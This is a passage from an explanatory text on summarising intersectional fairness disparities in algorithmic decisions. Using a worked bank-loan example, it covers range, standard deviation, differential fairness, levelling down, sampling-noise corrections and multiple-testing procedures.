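The loan example has only four false negative rates, so a reader can see at once that the rate for Black women is the highest. Comparing rates gets harder with more groups or more models. A bank choosing among seven candidate models, with ten groups and three rates per group, has 210 figures to compare. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) points out that full tables keep the detail but are hard to use when an organisation has to select a model, check it against a limit or train it to be fairer. An automatic training procedure, for instance, needs a single number to reduce.

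The range and the standard deviation are a good pair for this purpose. Neither requires a reference group, so the analyst does not have to decide whether to compare everyone with white men or with the best-off group. The range is the largest gap between any two groups, but it depends on only those two. The standard deviation uses every group. For K groups with rates r₁ to r_K and mean m,

range = highest rate − lowest rate

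standard deviation = √[ Σ(rᵢ − m)² / (K − 1) ].

The bank's false negative rates are 10%, 10%, 15% and 30%, with a mean of 16.25%. The differences from the mean are −6.25, −6.25, −1.25 and 13.75 points, and their squares add up to 268.75. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The same calculation gives the standard deviations of the other two rates.

| Rate | Range | Standard deviation |
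|---|---|---|
| **FNR** | 30 − 10 = 20 points | 9.5 points |
| **FPR** | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 4.1 points |
| **PDR** | 62 − 40 = 22 points | 10.1 points |

The standard deviation doesn't require a reference group, even though its formula measures distances from the mean. It can also be calculated from the gaps between pairs of groups, because its square is always half the average squared gap. For the false negative rates, the six squared gaps are 0, 25, 25, 400, 400 and 225. Their average is 179.2, and half of that is 89.6, so the standard deviation is about 9.5.

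Some analysts divide by K instead of K − 1, which gives 8.2 points for the false negative rates. This is defensible because the four groups are not a sample from a larger set. By default, the Python library NumPy divides by K, while the library pandas divides by K − 1. With four groups, dividing by K − 1 gives a result 15% larger, which is enough to create an apparent difference between two audits of the same bank.

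### Different patterns with the same range

Four groups can have a range of 20 points in very different ways.

| Pattern | Rates | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One group apart** | 10, 10, 10, 30 | 20 | 10.0 |
| **Two blocks** | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 20 | 11.5 |
| **Evenly spaced** | 10, 16.7, 23.3, 30 | 20 | 8.6 |
| **Two in the middle** | 10, 20, 20, 30 | 20 | 8.2 |

For a given range R, the standard deviation is largest when half the groups sit at each end of the range, and smallest when all the other groups sit halfway between the two extreme ones. This holds for any number of groups K, and the resulting limits are easy to derive if we divide by K when computing the standard deviation.

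The upper limit follows from the midpoint between the lowest and highest rates. Every group's rate is within R/2 of this midpoint, so the average squared distance from it is at most R²/4. The average squared distance from the mean can't be larger, because the mean is the point that minimises this average. The standard deviation is therefore at most R/2.

For the lower limit, look only at the two extreme groups. Their squared distances from the mean add up to at least R²/2, which happens when the mean lies exactly halfway between them. The other groups can add nothing less than zero. Dividing by K and taking the root gives at least R/√(2K). So

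R/√(2K) ≤ standard deviation ≤ R/2.

With K = 4 and R = 20, the limits are 7.1 and 10. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K multiplies both limits by √(K/(K − 1)), which gives 8.2 and 11.5, the lowest and highest values in the table. A published standard deviation outside these limits must be wrong.

With two groups, the lower and upper limits on the standard deviation coincide, so it adds nothing to the range. With the 14 groups of a New York City audit and a range of 20 points, the standard deviation can lie anywhere from 3.9 to 10.4, so it is worth reporting as well.

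The range is more sensitive than the standard deviation to a single badly treated group. If one of K groups is R points away from the others, which all share the same rate, the range is R but the standard deviation is R/√K. A group 20 points from the rest gives a standard deviation of 10 points among 4 groups but only 5.3 among 14. The average gap between pairs shrinks even faster, from 10 points to 2.9. For this reason, *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023), which develops measures for clinical risk models, reports the largest gap as well as the average gap. Its third measure is the variance of the gaps between pairs, which is easy to confuse with the variance of the group rates. The rates 10, 10, 30, 30 have the largest variance in the table above, but the gaps between pairs vary most for 10, 10, 10, 30.

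### What the two numbers leave out

Neither the range nor the standard deviation shows which group is worse off. If the bank refused 30% of creditworthy white men and 10% of creditworthy Black women, instead of the reverse, the range would still be 20 points and the standard deviation 9.5.

That swap would also increase the number of applicants the bank wrongly refuses from 138 to 248, because white men are by far the largest group. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a criterion by Molina and Loiseau that does count the people affected. A system passes if the expected number of people who face a disparity larger than some ε is below a fraction δ of the population. If disparity is measured from the pooled false negative rate and ε is 10 percentage points, only the 50 creditworthy Black women exceed it, or 4.1% of the 1,230 creditworthy applicants.

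The range and standard deviation also don't show the level of the rates. Rates of 60%, 60%, 65% and 80% have the same range and standard deviation as the bank's, but with those rates the bank would turn away most of its good customers. Neither measure shows whether race and sex interact, and sampling noise tends to increase both measures.

Weighting by group size makes the standard deviation reflect how many people are in each group. If group i has rate rᵢ and makes up a share wᵢ of the cases in the denominator, and p is the pooled rate, the weighted standard deviation is √[Σwᵢ(rᵢ − p)²].

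| Rate | Unweighted, dividing by K − 1 | Unweighted, dividing by K | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FNR** | 9.5 points | 8.2 points | 4.1 points |
| **FPR** | 4.1 points | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |
| **PDR** | 10.1 points | 8.8 points | 5.4 points |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, since the weights add up to 1. For the false negative rate, weighting halves the standard deviation because 88% of creditworthy applicants are white and have the same rate of 10%. The weighted figure describes the disparity that a randomly chosen creditworthy applicant would face. Weighting by size reduces the influence of unreliable rates in tiny groups, but also of the bank's treatment of Black women. Monnier and colleagues also mention giving small groups extra weight because they may be more vulnerable to discrimination, but that makes the noisiest rates count most. For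 an audit of race and sex, the unweighted version seems the better default, with the group counts printed beside it.

### Other summary measures

The table below shows several alternative measures calculated from the bank's false negative rates and from its true positive rates of 90%, 90%, 85% and 70%, which describe the same decisions.

| Measure | Formula | On FNR | On true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
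| **Mean absolute deviation** | Σ\|rᵢ − m\| / K | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| **Largest deviation from the mean** | max \|rᵢ − m\| | 13.75 points | 13.75 points |
| **Size-weighted subgroup unfairness** | max wᵢ\|rᵢ − p\| | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| **Max-min ratio** | highest / lowest | 3.00 | 1.29 |
| **Log ratio** | ln(highest / lowest) | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| **Entropy index** | Σ[(rᵢ/m)² − 1] / 2K | 0.127 | 0.005 |

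The first two belong to the same family as the standard deviation. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show this with the generalised mean, which raises each group's distance from the mean to a power, averages the results and takes the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives the mean absolute deviation, a power of 2 gives the standard deviation (dividing by K), and as the power grows without limit the result approaches the largest deviation. Higher powers give more weight to the largest deviations, so the three values for the bank rise from 6.9 to 8.2 to 13.75 points.

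The last three measures in the table depend on ratios, so they change when the analyst counts approvals instead of refusals. They also rise when rates are low. In the bar-exam model that Ghosh and colleagues examined, the eight false negative rates have a range of 6.3 points and a standard deviation of 2.1, both far below the bank's. But the highest rate is 27 times the lowest, compared with 3 times for the bank. The bar-exam model's errors are therefore spread less evenly across groups in relative terms, even though the bank wrongly refuses many more people in its worst-off group.

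Entropy indices come from economics, where researchers use them to measure income inequality. The version in the table equals the variance (with divisor K) divided by twice the squared mean. It is useful because total inequality splits exactly into a part between larger groups and a part within them. But dividing by the squared mean makes the bank look 27 times as unequal in refusing creditworthy applicants as in approving them.

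Mutual information, which is also based on entropy, does not depend on the label. It measures how much knowing someone's group reduces the uncertainty about the decision. For the bank's creditworthy applicants, the reduction is less than 2%. This low figure does not rule out a large gap for the 50 Black women, who barely affect it because mutual information weights each group by its size.

#### Differential fairness

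*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proposed the requirement mentioned earlier, that the ratio between any two groups' rates lie between e^−ε and e^ε. The requirement applies equally to groups of every size and to every decision, refusals as well as approvals. The smallest ε that satisfies it is the system's differential fairness score, and a score of zero means that all groups have equal rates.

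Checking refusals as well as approvals can change the score. The bank's approvals alone give an ε of 0.44, but the most extreme ratio for refusals is 60/38, which raises ε to 0.46. The change is much larger in a university admissions example from Foulds and colleagues, where the university admits 81 of 87 applicants in one race-gender group and 55 of 80 in another. Those admission rates, 93% and 69%, give a log ratio of only 0.30, but the refusal rates, 7% and 31%, raise ε to 1.51.

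Foulds and colleagues also prove that the score, like the lowest impact ratio, is never better for combined groups than for race or gender alone, so an auditor who limits ε for the combined groups also limits it for each attribute separately. In the admissions example, the score is 0.87 for race and 0.23 for gender. Under a second interpretation, borrowed from privacy research, e^ε limits how much a decision reveals about the person. Someone who learns that the bank refused an applicant should multiply the odds that the applicant is a Black woman rather than a white man by 60/38, or 1.58.

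*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to error rates. It applies the same limits to the ratios of true positive rates and false positive rates, and equalized odds requires both ratios to fall within them. The bank scores 0.25 for true positive rates and 0.69 for false positive rates. If the auditor used false negative rates instead of true positive rates, the 0.25 would become 1.10, so auditors need to agree on the formula before they compare results.

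Ratios break down when a group's rate is zero, which happens easily in small groups. Both research teams therefore add a small constant to the counts. If the constant is 1 for each outcome, a group with no refusals among 20 people gets a rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, instead of 0%. This keeps the score finite, but the score can then depend largely on the constant chosen.

#### Size-weighted subgroup unfairness

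With the size weighting of Kearns and colleagues, the gaps in the bank's approval rates are 1.4 points for white men, 0.9 each for Black women and Black men, and 0.4 for white women. The score is the largest of these weighted gaps, so it comes from white men, even though the bank approves them only 3 points more often than average and approves Black women 19 points less often.

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the effect of group size with a system that gives a favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The size-weighted score is 0.175 if the minority is half the population, but about 0.014 if it is 2%. Differential fairness is ln 8, or about 2.08, in both cases. They conclude that the weighting fails to protect minorities.

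Their experiment with COMPAS data supports the argument. A standard classifier had a size-weighted score of 0.062 and a differential fairness score of 0.90. Training a classifier to reduce the size-weighted score lowered it to 0.017, but differential fairness fell only to 0.83. Training on differential fairness lowered both, to 0.015 and 0.21. Accuracy was 70.0% for the standard classifier, 69.0% for the one trained on the size-weighted score and 68.6% for the one trained on differential fairness. Training on differential fairness therefore reduced the ratio between the best-treated and worst-treated groups from about 2.5 to 1.2 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

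#### Face recognition and the geometric mean

The range can hide large relative differences between groups when error rates are very small. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software and measures its false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts as the same person. These rates are tiny, but they can differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or even 100. If three groups have a rate of 1 in a million and a fourth has 100 in a million, the range is only about 0.01 percentage points, even though an impostor from the fourth group is 100 times as likely to be wrongly accepted as one from the other three.

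A ratio suits this case better, but its denominator, the lowest rate, is estimated from very few errors. A NIST report by Patrick Grother on summarising demographic differentials, published as a draft in 2022, discusses dividing the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the Kth root of the product of K rates). In the example, the highest rate is 100 times the lowest and 32 times the geometric mean. If one of the low rates were 0.1 in a million, the first ratio would rise to 1,000 but the second only to 56. Both ratios are undefined if any group's rate is zero. For the bank's false negative rates, the geometric mean is 14.6%, and the highest rate is 2.1 times that.

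### Levelling down

All these measures compare groups only with one another, so a system can improve its score by treating the better-off groups worse, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose the bank raises its wrongful refusals of white men and white women from 10% to 15%. The four groups' rates become 15%, 15%, 15% and 30%. The range falls from 20 to 15 points and the standard deviation from 9.5 to 7.5, but the bank has refused another 54 creditworthy people and no Black woman is better off. If it had instead approved five more creditworthy Black women, their rate would have fallen to 20%, the range to 10 points and the standard deviation to 4.8.

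*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect in methods meant to make classifiers fairer. In one experiment, a classifier judged whether people in photographs were smiling, and four attributes, including sex and apparent youth, defined the groups. An ordinary classifier had false positive rates from 8% in the best-off group to 36% in the worst-off. A correction called FairGrad changed these to 14% and 39%. Both rates got worse, but the range shrank from 28 to 25 points and the differential fairness score improved from 0.36 to 0.34.

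Three of the four corrections levelled down in this experiment by the researchers' definition. That definition is broad, because it applies whenever either the best-off or the worst-off group does worse than under the ordinary classifier. One of the three, INLP, qualifies because the best-off group's rate rose from 8% to 9%, even though the worst-off group's fell from 36% to 34%. Many people would accept that trade, and both changes are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

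The number of attributes mattered more. Compared with the ordinary classifier, the best correction lowered the worst-off group's false positive rate by 26 points with one attribute and by 3 points with four. The methods had similar overall accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown that some groups had become worse off.

Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a score that combines the relative and the absolute position of the groups. If w is the error rate of the worst-off group and b that of the best-off, their formula amounts to

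α × w + (1 − α) × b/w,

where a lower score is better and α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the absolute part. They recommend 0.5 unless there is a reason to choose another value.

The second term is backwards as a measure of inequality, because it equals 1, its worst value, when the two groups have the same error rate, and falls as their rates move apart. With α = 0.5, the bank's rates of 10% and 30% give a score of 0.32. If the bank brought the rates for Black men and Black women down to 10%, so that all four groups were equal, the score would rise to 0.55. The published results for the smiling classifier follow this formula. But one of the same paper's worked comparisons, between a model with true positive rates of 50% and 60% and another with 65% and 95%, gives the stated result only if the second term is 1 − b/w.

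That correction restores the preference for equality, but the score can then improve when the bank levels down. If the bank raises b from 10% to 15%, w stays at 30% and 1 − b/w falls from 0.67 to 0.50, so the corrected score improves for every α below 1. FairGrad would also score better than the ordinary classifier at α = 0.5. A weighted sum can't reliably expose levelling down if part of it rewards a smaller 1 − b/w. It is simpler to report the highest error rate, or better still every group's rate, next to the range and standard deviation. If the range has shrunk and no group's error rate has risen, the bank has not levelled down on that rate.

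The other error rate needs the same check. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, generated extra training examples for small groups by combining examples from the larger groups that contain them. For Black women, these would be Black people and women. On the smiling task, the worst-off group's false positive rate fell from 34% to 21% and the best-off group's from 6% to 2%, which looks like the opposite of levelling down. But balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 81% to 76%. If false positives became rarer overall, the true positive rate must have dropped by more than 10 points. Part of the fall in false positives probably came from the classifier labelling fewer faces as smiling in general, which also made it miss more real smiles.

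### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Monnier and colleagues argue that researchers usually summarise disparities by the worst one without considering other measures. They call the choice of summary a "meta-metric", a term from Lum and colleagues, and divide it into three decisions. The first is whether to compare the groups with one another or with a mean. The second is how to combine the gaps, for example by adding them, adding their squares, taking the largest or counting those above a threshold. The third is whether to weight the gaps. The largest gap between pairs is the range, and the square root of the summed squared gaps between pairs always ranks systems in the same order as the standard deviation.

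They first compared invented sets of four rates, each with a lowest rate of 10% and a highest of 90%. The range is 80 points for every set, so it doesn't distinguish between them. For any two of these sets, at least two of the other measures gave opposite rankings. The patterns from the start of this section show how that happens.

| Rates | Standard deviation | Largest deviation from the mean | Average gap between pairs | Pairs more than 8 points apart |
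|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10, 10, 10, 30** | 10.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 3 of 6 |
| **10, 10, 30, 30** | 11.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 4 of 6 |
| **10, 16.7, 23.3, 30** | 8.6 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 3 of 6 |
| **10, 20, 20, 30** | 8.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5 of 6 |

The last row has the lowest standard deviation but the most pairs above the threshold, because moving two groups to the middle replaces a few large gaps with several moderate ones. This lowers the sum of squares used to calculate the standard deviation but increases the number of gaps that exceed the threshold.

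In the second experiment, which used real data, Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard classifiers to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult data set from the 1994 US census. They computed true positive rates for ten groups defined by sex and race and ranked the classifiers by each fairness measure. Each classifier came first on at least one measure. A support vector machine was the fairest by range and by mutual information but the least fair by every threshold count. A decision tree ranked poorly by range and standard deviation but first by the share of pairs of groups whose rates were more than 20 percentage points apart.

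Some of this disagreement may be noise. The researchers estimated the rates by simple counting. Morina and colleagues note that over 85% of the roughly 32,000 people in Adult's training data are white, which leaves only hundreds in the smallest groups. The true positive rate depends only on people who earn more than $50,000, and the smallest groups contain few of them. A handful of predictions could move a small group's rate, and all nine pairs that include the group, past a threshold.

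A third experiment tested how often the measures disagree when there is no noise. Monnier and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rates for four groups and another 1,000 for eight, ranked them by several measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.73 and 0.87 for four groups and between 0.49 and 0.79 for eight, and generally continued to fall as they added groups, up to 20. A τ of 0.73 means that two measures agree on about 86% of comparisons, and 0.49 means about 75%. So with the four groups of the loan example, the choice of measure will usually not change which of two very different models looks fairer. It matters for close calls, and more so when an audit has many groups. The rank of a single set of rates can also change greatly. One set's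 rank differed by 853 places out of 1,000 between the summed and the largest deviation from the mean.

Monnier and colleagues conclude that analysts should first decide which pattern worries them and then choose a measure sensitive to it. The largest deviation from the mean suits a concern about one isolated group, as the table confirms. The summed deviations from the mean respond most to blocks, and the summed gaps between pairs respond to differences spread across all groups. For COMPAS, where the fear is that one group bears a much higher risk of wrongful detention, they suggest the share of pairs whose gap exceeds a high threshold. This measure reflects that fear less directly than the range does. With a threshold of 15 points, the two-block pattern in the table has four such pairs and the isolated-group pattern only three, and a gap of 16 points counts as much as one of 60.

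The freedom to choose also lets a developer pick whichever measure makes a model look best. Han and colleagues propose a checklist that would make this harder. Researchers would publish the size of each group, the rate they compare, and the formula that combines the results across groups. They would also state whether they summarise the rates themselves, gaps or ratios, and give a reason for the choice. An auditor can also commit to the formula before computing any rates.

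## Separating real gaps from sampling noise

The bank's false negative rate of 30% for Black women comes from only 50 creditworthy applicants. If it had approved three more of them, the rate would be 24%. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of a gap could be due to chance in which 50 women happened to apply.

Chance matters even when the auditor has counted every application. That count gives the exact number of creditworthy Black women the bank turned away this year. But most audits are meant to measure how the bank's rule treats Black women in general, including those who apply next year, and for that purpose the 50 women are a sample.

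### The precision of a single rate

A rate r measured on n people has a standard error of √[r(1 − r)/n]. This estimates how far the measured rate would typically fall from the true rate if the auditor repeated the audit on new samples of the same size. For the 50 Black women, whose measured rate is 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points.

The simplest 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, here from 17% to 43%. Over many repeated audits, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. Wang (2026), in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, warns against using the Wald interval for small groups and for rates near 0 or 1. If the bank refused none of 20 people, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though 20 approvals can't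 prove that the bank never refuses anyone in the group.

Wang recommends the Wilson interval instead. It contains every possible true rate t that is compatible with the measured rate r in the sense that

|r − t| ≤ 1.96 × √[t(1 − t)/n].

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the measured rate, so the standard error isn't zero when the measured rate is. With no refusals among 20 people, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 16%.

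| Group | FNR | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 60 / 600 = 10% | 1.2 points | 7.8% to 12.7% |
| **White women** | 48 / 480 = 10% | 1.4 points | 7.6% to 13.0% |
| **Black men** | 15 / 100 = 15% | 3.6 points | 9.3% to 23.3% |
| **Black women** | 15 / 50 = 30% | 6.5 points | 19.1% to 43.8% |

Two groups' intervals can overlap even when the gap between their rates is larger than chance would readily explain, because the standard error of a gap between two separate groups is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is less than SE₁ + SE₂. Wang warns against concluding from overlap that two rates may be equal. The intervals for Black men and Black women overlap, but the gap between them is 15 points with a standard error of 7.4, so its interval runs from 0.5 to 29.5 points and just excludes zero. The gap between Black women and white women is clearer, with an interval from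 7 to 33 points.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. If some people appear several times, as in the hospital data, the intervals come out too narrow. The intervals also account only for sampling noise, not for wrong labels or for records that leave out some kinds of applicants.

### Why summary measures come out too high

Suppose the bank's true false negative rate is 10% for all four groups. The measured rates would still differ because of sampling noise. The rate for Black women would be the least precise, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The variance across groups would average 7.6 squared points, which corresponds to a standard deviation (the square root) of about 2.8 points.

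Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that sampling noise inflates the usual summary measures of gaps between groups. Errors in an individual group's rate average out to zero, but errors in either direction can increase a measure of spread. If a group's true rate equals the mean, an error of 3 points in either direction adds 3 points to its distance from the mean. Noise also inflates the range, because the range uses the highest and lowest measured rates, which are more likely than the others to contain errors that widen it.

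The bias grows when an auditor splits a fixed sample into more groups. The table below shows this for the bank's 1,230 creditworthy applicants, split into equal groups, assuming a true rate of 10% for everyone. The figures are approximate, and the standard deviation is the square root of the average variance.

| Number of groups | People per group | Standard deviation from noise alone | Average range from noise alone |
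|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 615 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 308 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 8 | 154 | 2.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 14 | 88 | 3.2 points | 10.9 points |

A bank that treated all groups equally would still show a range of about 11 points across the 14 groups of a New York City audit because of sampling noise. Comparing its range by sex with its range by race and sex would wrongly suggest that the combined groups reveal hidden unfairness.

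Lum and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six measures they tested, including the range, the max-min ratio and the entropy index, were too high on average, and all became more biased as the number of groups grew. They also note that a few groups of very unequal size can produce more bias than many equal ones. In the bank's data, for example, noise alone gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points with the actual group sizes but only 1.7 with four equal groups. A developer misled by an exaggerated measure may try to remove a gap that doesn't exist and make the model less accurate for everyone.

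### Correcting the variance

For most of these measures there is no simple formula for the bias, but there is one for the variance. Write each measured rate as rᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ, where tᵢ is the true rate and eᵢ is an independent error with mean zero and variance σᵢ². With K groups and a mean measured rate m,

Σ(rᵢ − m)² = Σrᵢ² − Km².

Noise adds Σσᵢ² to the average value of the first term on the right and Σσᵢ²/K to that of the second. The difference is Σσᵢ² × (K − 1)/K, and dividing by K − 1 to get the variance leaves Σσᵢ²/K. So

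average observed variance = true variance + mean sampling variance.

The correction subtracts the mean of the squared standard errors from the observed variance and replaces a negative result with zero. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine results from many studies have long used it to estimate how much the studies really differ.

The observed variance of the bank's false negative rates is 89.6. The squared standard errors are 1.5, 1.9, 12.8 and 42.0, with a mean of 14.5. Subtracting this mean from the observed variance leaves 75.1, so the corrected standard deviation is 8.7 points instead of 9.5.

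| Rate | Observed variance | Mean sampling variance | Observed standard deviation | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FNR** | 89.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 points | 8.7 points |
| **FPR** | 16.7 | 9.7 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| **PDR** | 102.7 | 10.5 | 10.1 points | 9.6 points |

The correction barely changes the false negative rate and the positive decision rate. Noise could account for more than half of the variance in the false positive rates, so an auditor has much less reason to worry about that variance.

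The correction can be too small when a very small group has no errors. That group's estimated standard error is zero, so it adds nothing to the amount subtracted, even though its rate may be the least reliable.

### Why the bootstrap fails

An auditor who reports the corrected standard deviation will also want an interval for it, usually computed with the bootstrap. A computer draws 50 people at random from the 50 creditworthy Black women, allowing repeats, does the same for the other groups, and recalculates the corrected standard deviation. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

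Resampling works for many statistics but overstates the variance across groups. The measured rates already contain sampling noise, and each resample adds more because its rates scatter around the measured rates, not the true ones. For the bank's false negative rates, the observed variance of 89.6 rises to about 104 in an average resample. Subtracting the sampling variance once removes only the noise added by resampling and leaves the result near 90, which still includes the noise in the measured rates.

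Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise twice. They show that a resampled rate has a total sampling variance of about 2t(1 − t)/n − t(1 − t)/n², where t is the true rate. They estimate this variance from each resample by substituting the resampled rate for t. For the bank, the double-corrected resamples average about 76, close to the 75.1 from the direct correction.

The intervals were tested by simulating 5,000 people in 100 groups. In half of the scenarios, every group had a true rate of 80%, and in the other half, the true rates ranged from 10% to 90%. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of simulations.

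| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal rates, equal group sizes** | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| **Equal rates, unequal group sizes** | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| **Unequal rates, equal group sizes** | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| **Unequal rates, unequal group sizes** | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros in the uncorrected column are almost inevitable. If the true variance is zero, an interval must include zero to be correct, but the uncorrected variance is positive in any resample where the measured rates differ at all.

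Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult census data. Native Americans made up only 0.9% of the test set, or about 130 people. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in true positive rates across race groups, and across age groups, were clearly above zero. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal true positive rates.

An interval that includes zero is weak evidence of equality, though. In the loan example, the bank's double-corrected variance is zero or less in about 5% of resamples, mostly because few of the women drawn had been refused. The 95% interval for the standard deviation therefore runs from zero to about 15 points. Yet the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If we shuffle the group labels among the 1,230 creditworthy applicants, so that group cannot affect refusals, a range of 20 points or more appears less than once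 in a thousand shuffles. With only four groups, testing the gaps directly is better than relying on an interval for their spread.

### Tests that adapt to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that compares one group at a time with everyone else and chooses the test according to how much data there is.

1. Count the positive and negative decisions inside the group and outside it. To compare false negative rates, count only truly positive people.
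2. If all four counts are at least 30, use a large-sample test based on the Wald interval for the gap.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian test. This starts from a flat prior, which treats all possible rates as equally likely, and combines it with the counts to give a probability distribution for the gap. The middle 95% of that distribution is the credible interval.
4. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

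Different rates for the same group can require different tests. The bank approved 40 Black women and refused 60, enough of each to use the large-sample test on their positive decision rate. That rate is 20 points lower than everyone else's, and the interval for the gap, −30 to −10 points, excludes zero. But the bank refused only 15 creditworthy Black women, so their false negative rate requires the Bayesian test. The interval for that gap, about 8 to 33 points, also excludes zero.

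The Bayesian test matters most in tiny groups. One test set from the Adult data had two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other", and the classifier made a negative prediction for both. The large-sample interval for their gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two negative predictions can only produce negative predictions. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points.

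That interval is suitably wide, but the prior also influences it. A flat prior in effect adds one positive and one negative case to the group, which puts the estimated rate for the two girls at 25%, above the average for everyone else. When Ferrara and colleagues used priors taken from the training data, the upper end of the interval fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 4. For a group this small, the choice of prior largely determines the result. For the 1,522 Black people in the test set, all the methods gave nearly the same interval.

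The test was also more consistent than a fixed limit. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data at random 20 times, retrained the classifier each time and compared their test with a rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small group, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the test never did. In the Adult data, the test flagged some gaps below 10 points because the groups were large enough for precise estimates.

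Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, it has to refuse at least 6 members of a group of 10 before the test detects a disparity. If it refuses half of everyone, it has to refuse 9 of the 10. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. Even with equal treatment, a group of 35 has a 2.5% chance (0.9³⁵) of being refused entirely, and the chance is higher for smaller groups. This is a serious limitation for highly selective decisions, such as hiring for a popular job.

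### Counting only the excess

A test gives a yes-or-no answer, which makes it hard to rank several models. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the intervals into a score called the significant excess. A group's excess is zero if its interval includes zero, and otherwise it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The model's score is the average excess over all groups.

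The bank's intervals for the gap in false negative rates between each group and everyone else include zero for white men, white women and Black men. The interval for Black women starts at about 8 points, so their excess is 8 points out of a measured gap of 20. The bank's score is the average excess over the four groups, 8 / 4 = 2 points.

The score also helps explain what goes wrong when developers train a model to remove every measured gap. In the researchers' test on data from 1,000 German loan applicants, a strong penalty on all gaps raised the model's log loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 0.53 to 0.69. A model that gave every applicant a 50% chance would also score 0.69, so the penalty had erased nearly everything the model had learned. With a penalty that mostly ignores gaps within the noise, the loss stayed near 0.53.

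One drawback of using the score in audits is that it depends on how much data the auditor has, so a company could keep its score low by collecting little data. If the bank had refused 60 of 200 creditworthy Black women instead of 15 of 50, their refusal rate would still be 30%, but their excess would rise from 8 to about 13 points.

An ordinary model had a statistically certified gap in true positive rates for about 27 of 35 groups in COMPAS, 61 of 221 in Adult and fewer than 1 of 31 in the German data. Each half of the German data set has only about 11 truly positive people per group, so the low count does not show that its model is the fairest. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified, and that the training method then does little to reduce it.

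### Testing many groups at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no gap. An auditor who runs 14 independent tests on a system with no gaps has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged comparisons. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true rates are equal. It then finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05 / m and flags every comparison up to that rank.

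The loan example has 12 comparisons if we test each of the four groups against everyone else on each of the three rates. These are the six smallest p-values from the two-proportion test that Bommasani and colleagues used:

| Rank | Comparison | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.05 / 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black women, FNR | 0.00002 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | Black women, PDR | 0.00007 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | Black men, PDR | 0.006 | 0.0125 |
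| 4 | White men, PDR | 0.009 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | White men, FPR | 0.030 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | Black women, FPR | 0.17 | 0.0250 |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag five comparisons. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first four. Bonferroni, which applies a p-value limit of 0.0042 to every test, keeps only the two for Black women.

A correction for multiple tests can make a finding depend on what else the auditor tested. The lower approval rate for Black men would pass a Bonferroni correction if the auditor ran eight tests, but not nine, so a company could hide this gap by adding comparisons. Wang advises naming a few primary comparisons before looking at the data, correcting for those, and treating everything else as a lead that needs further evidence.

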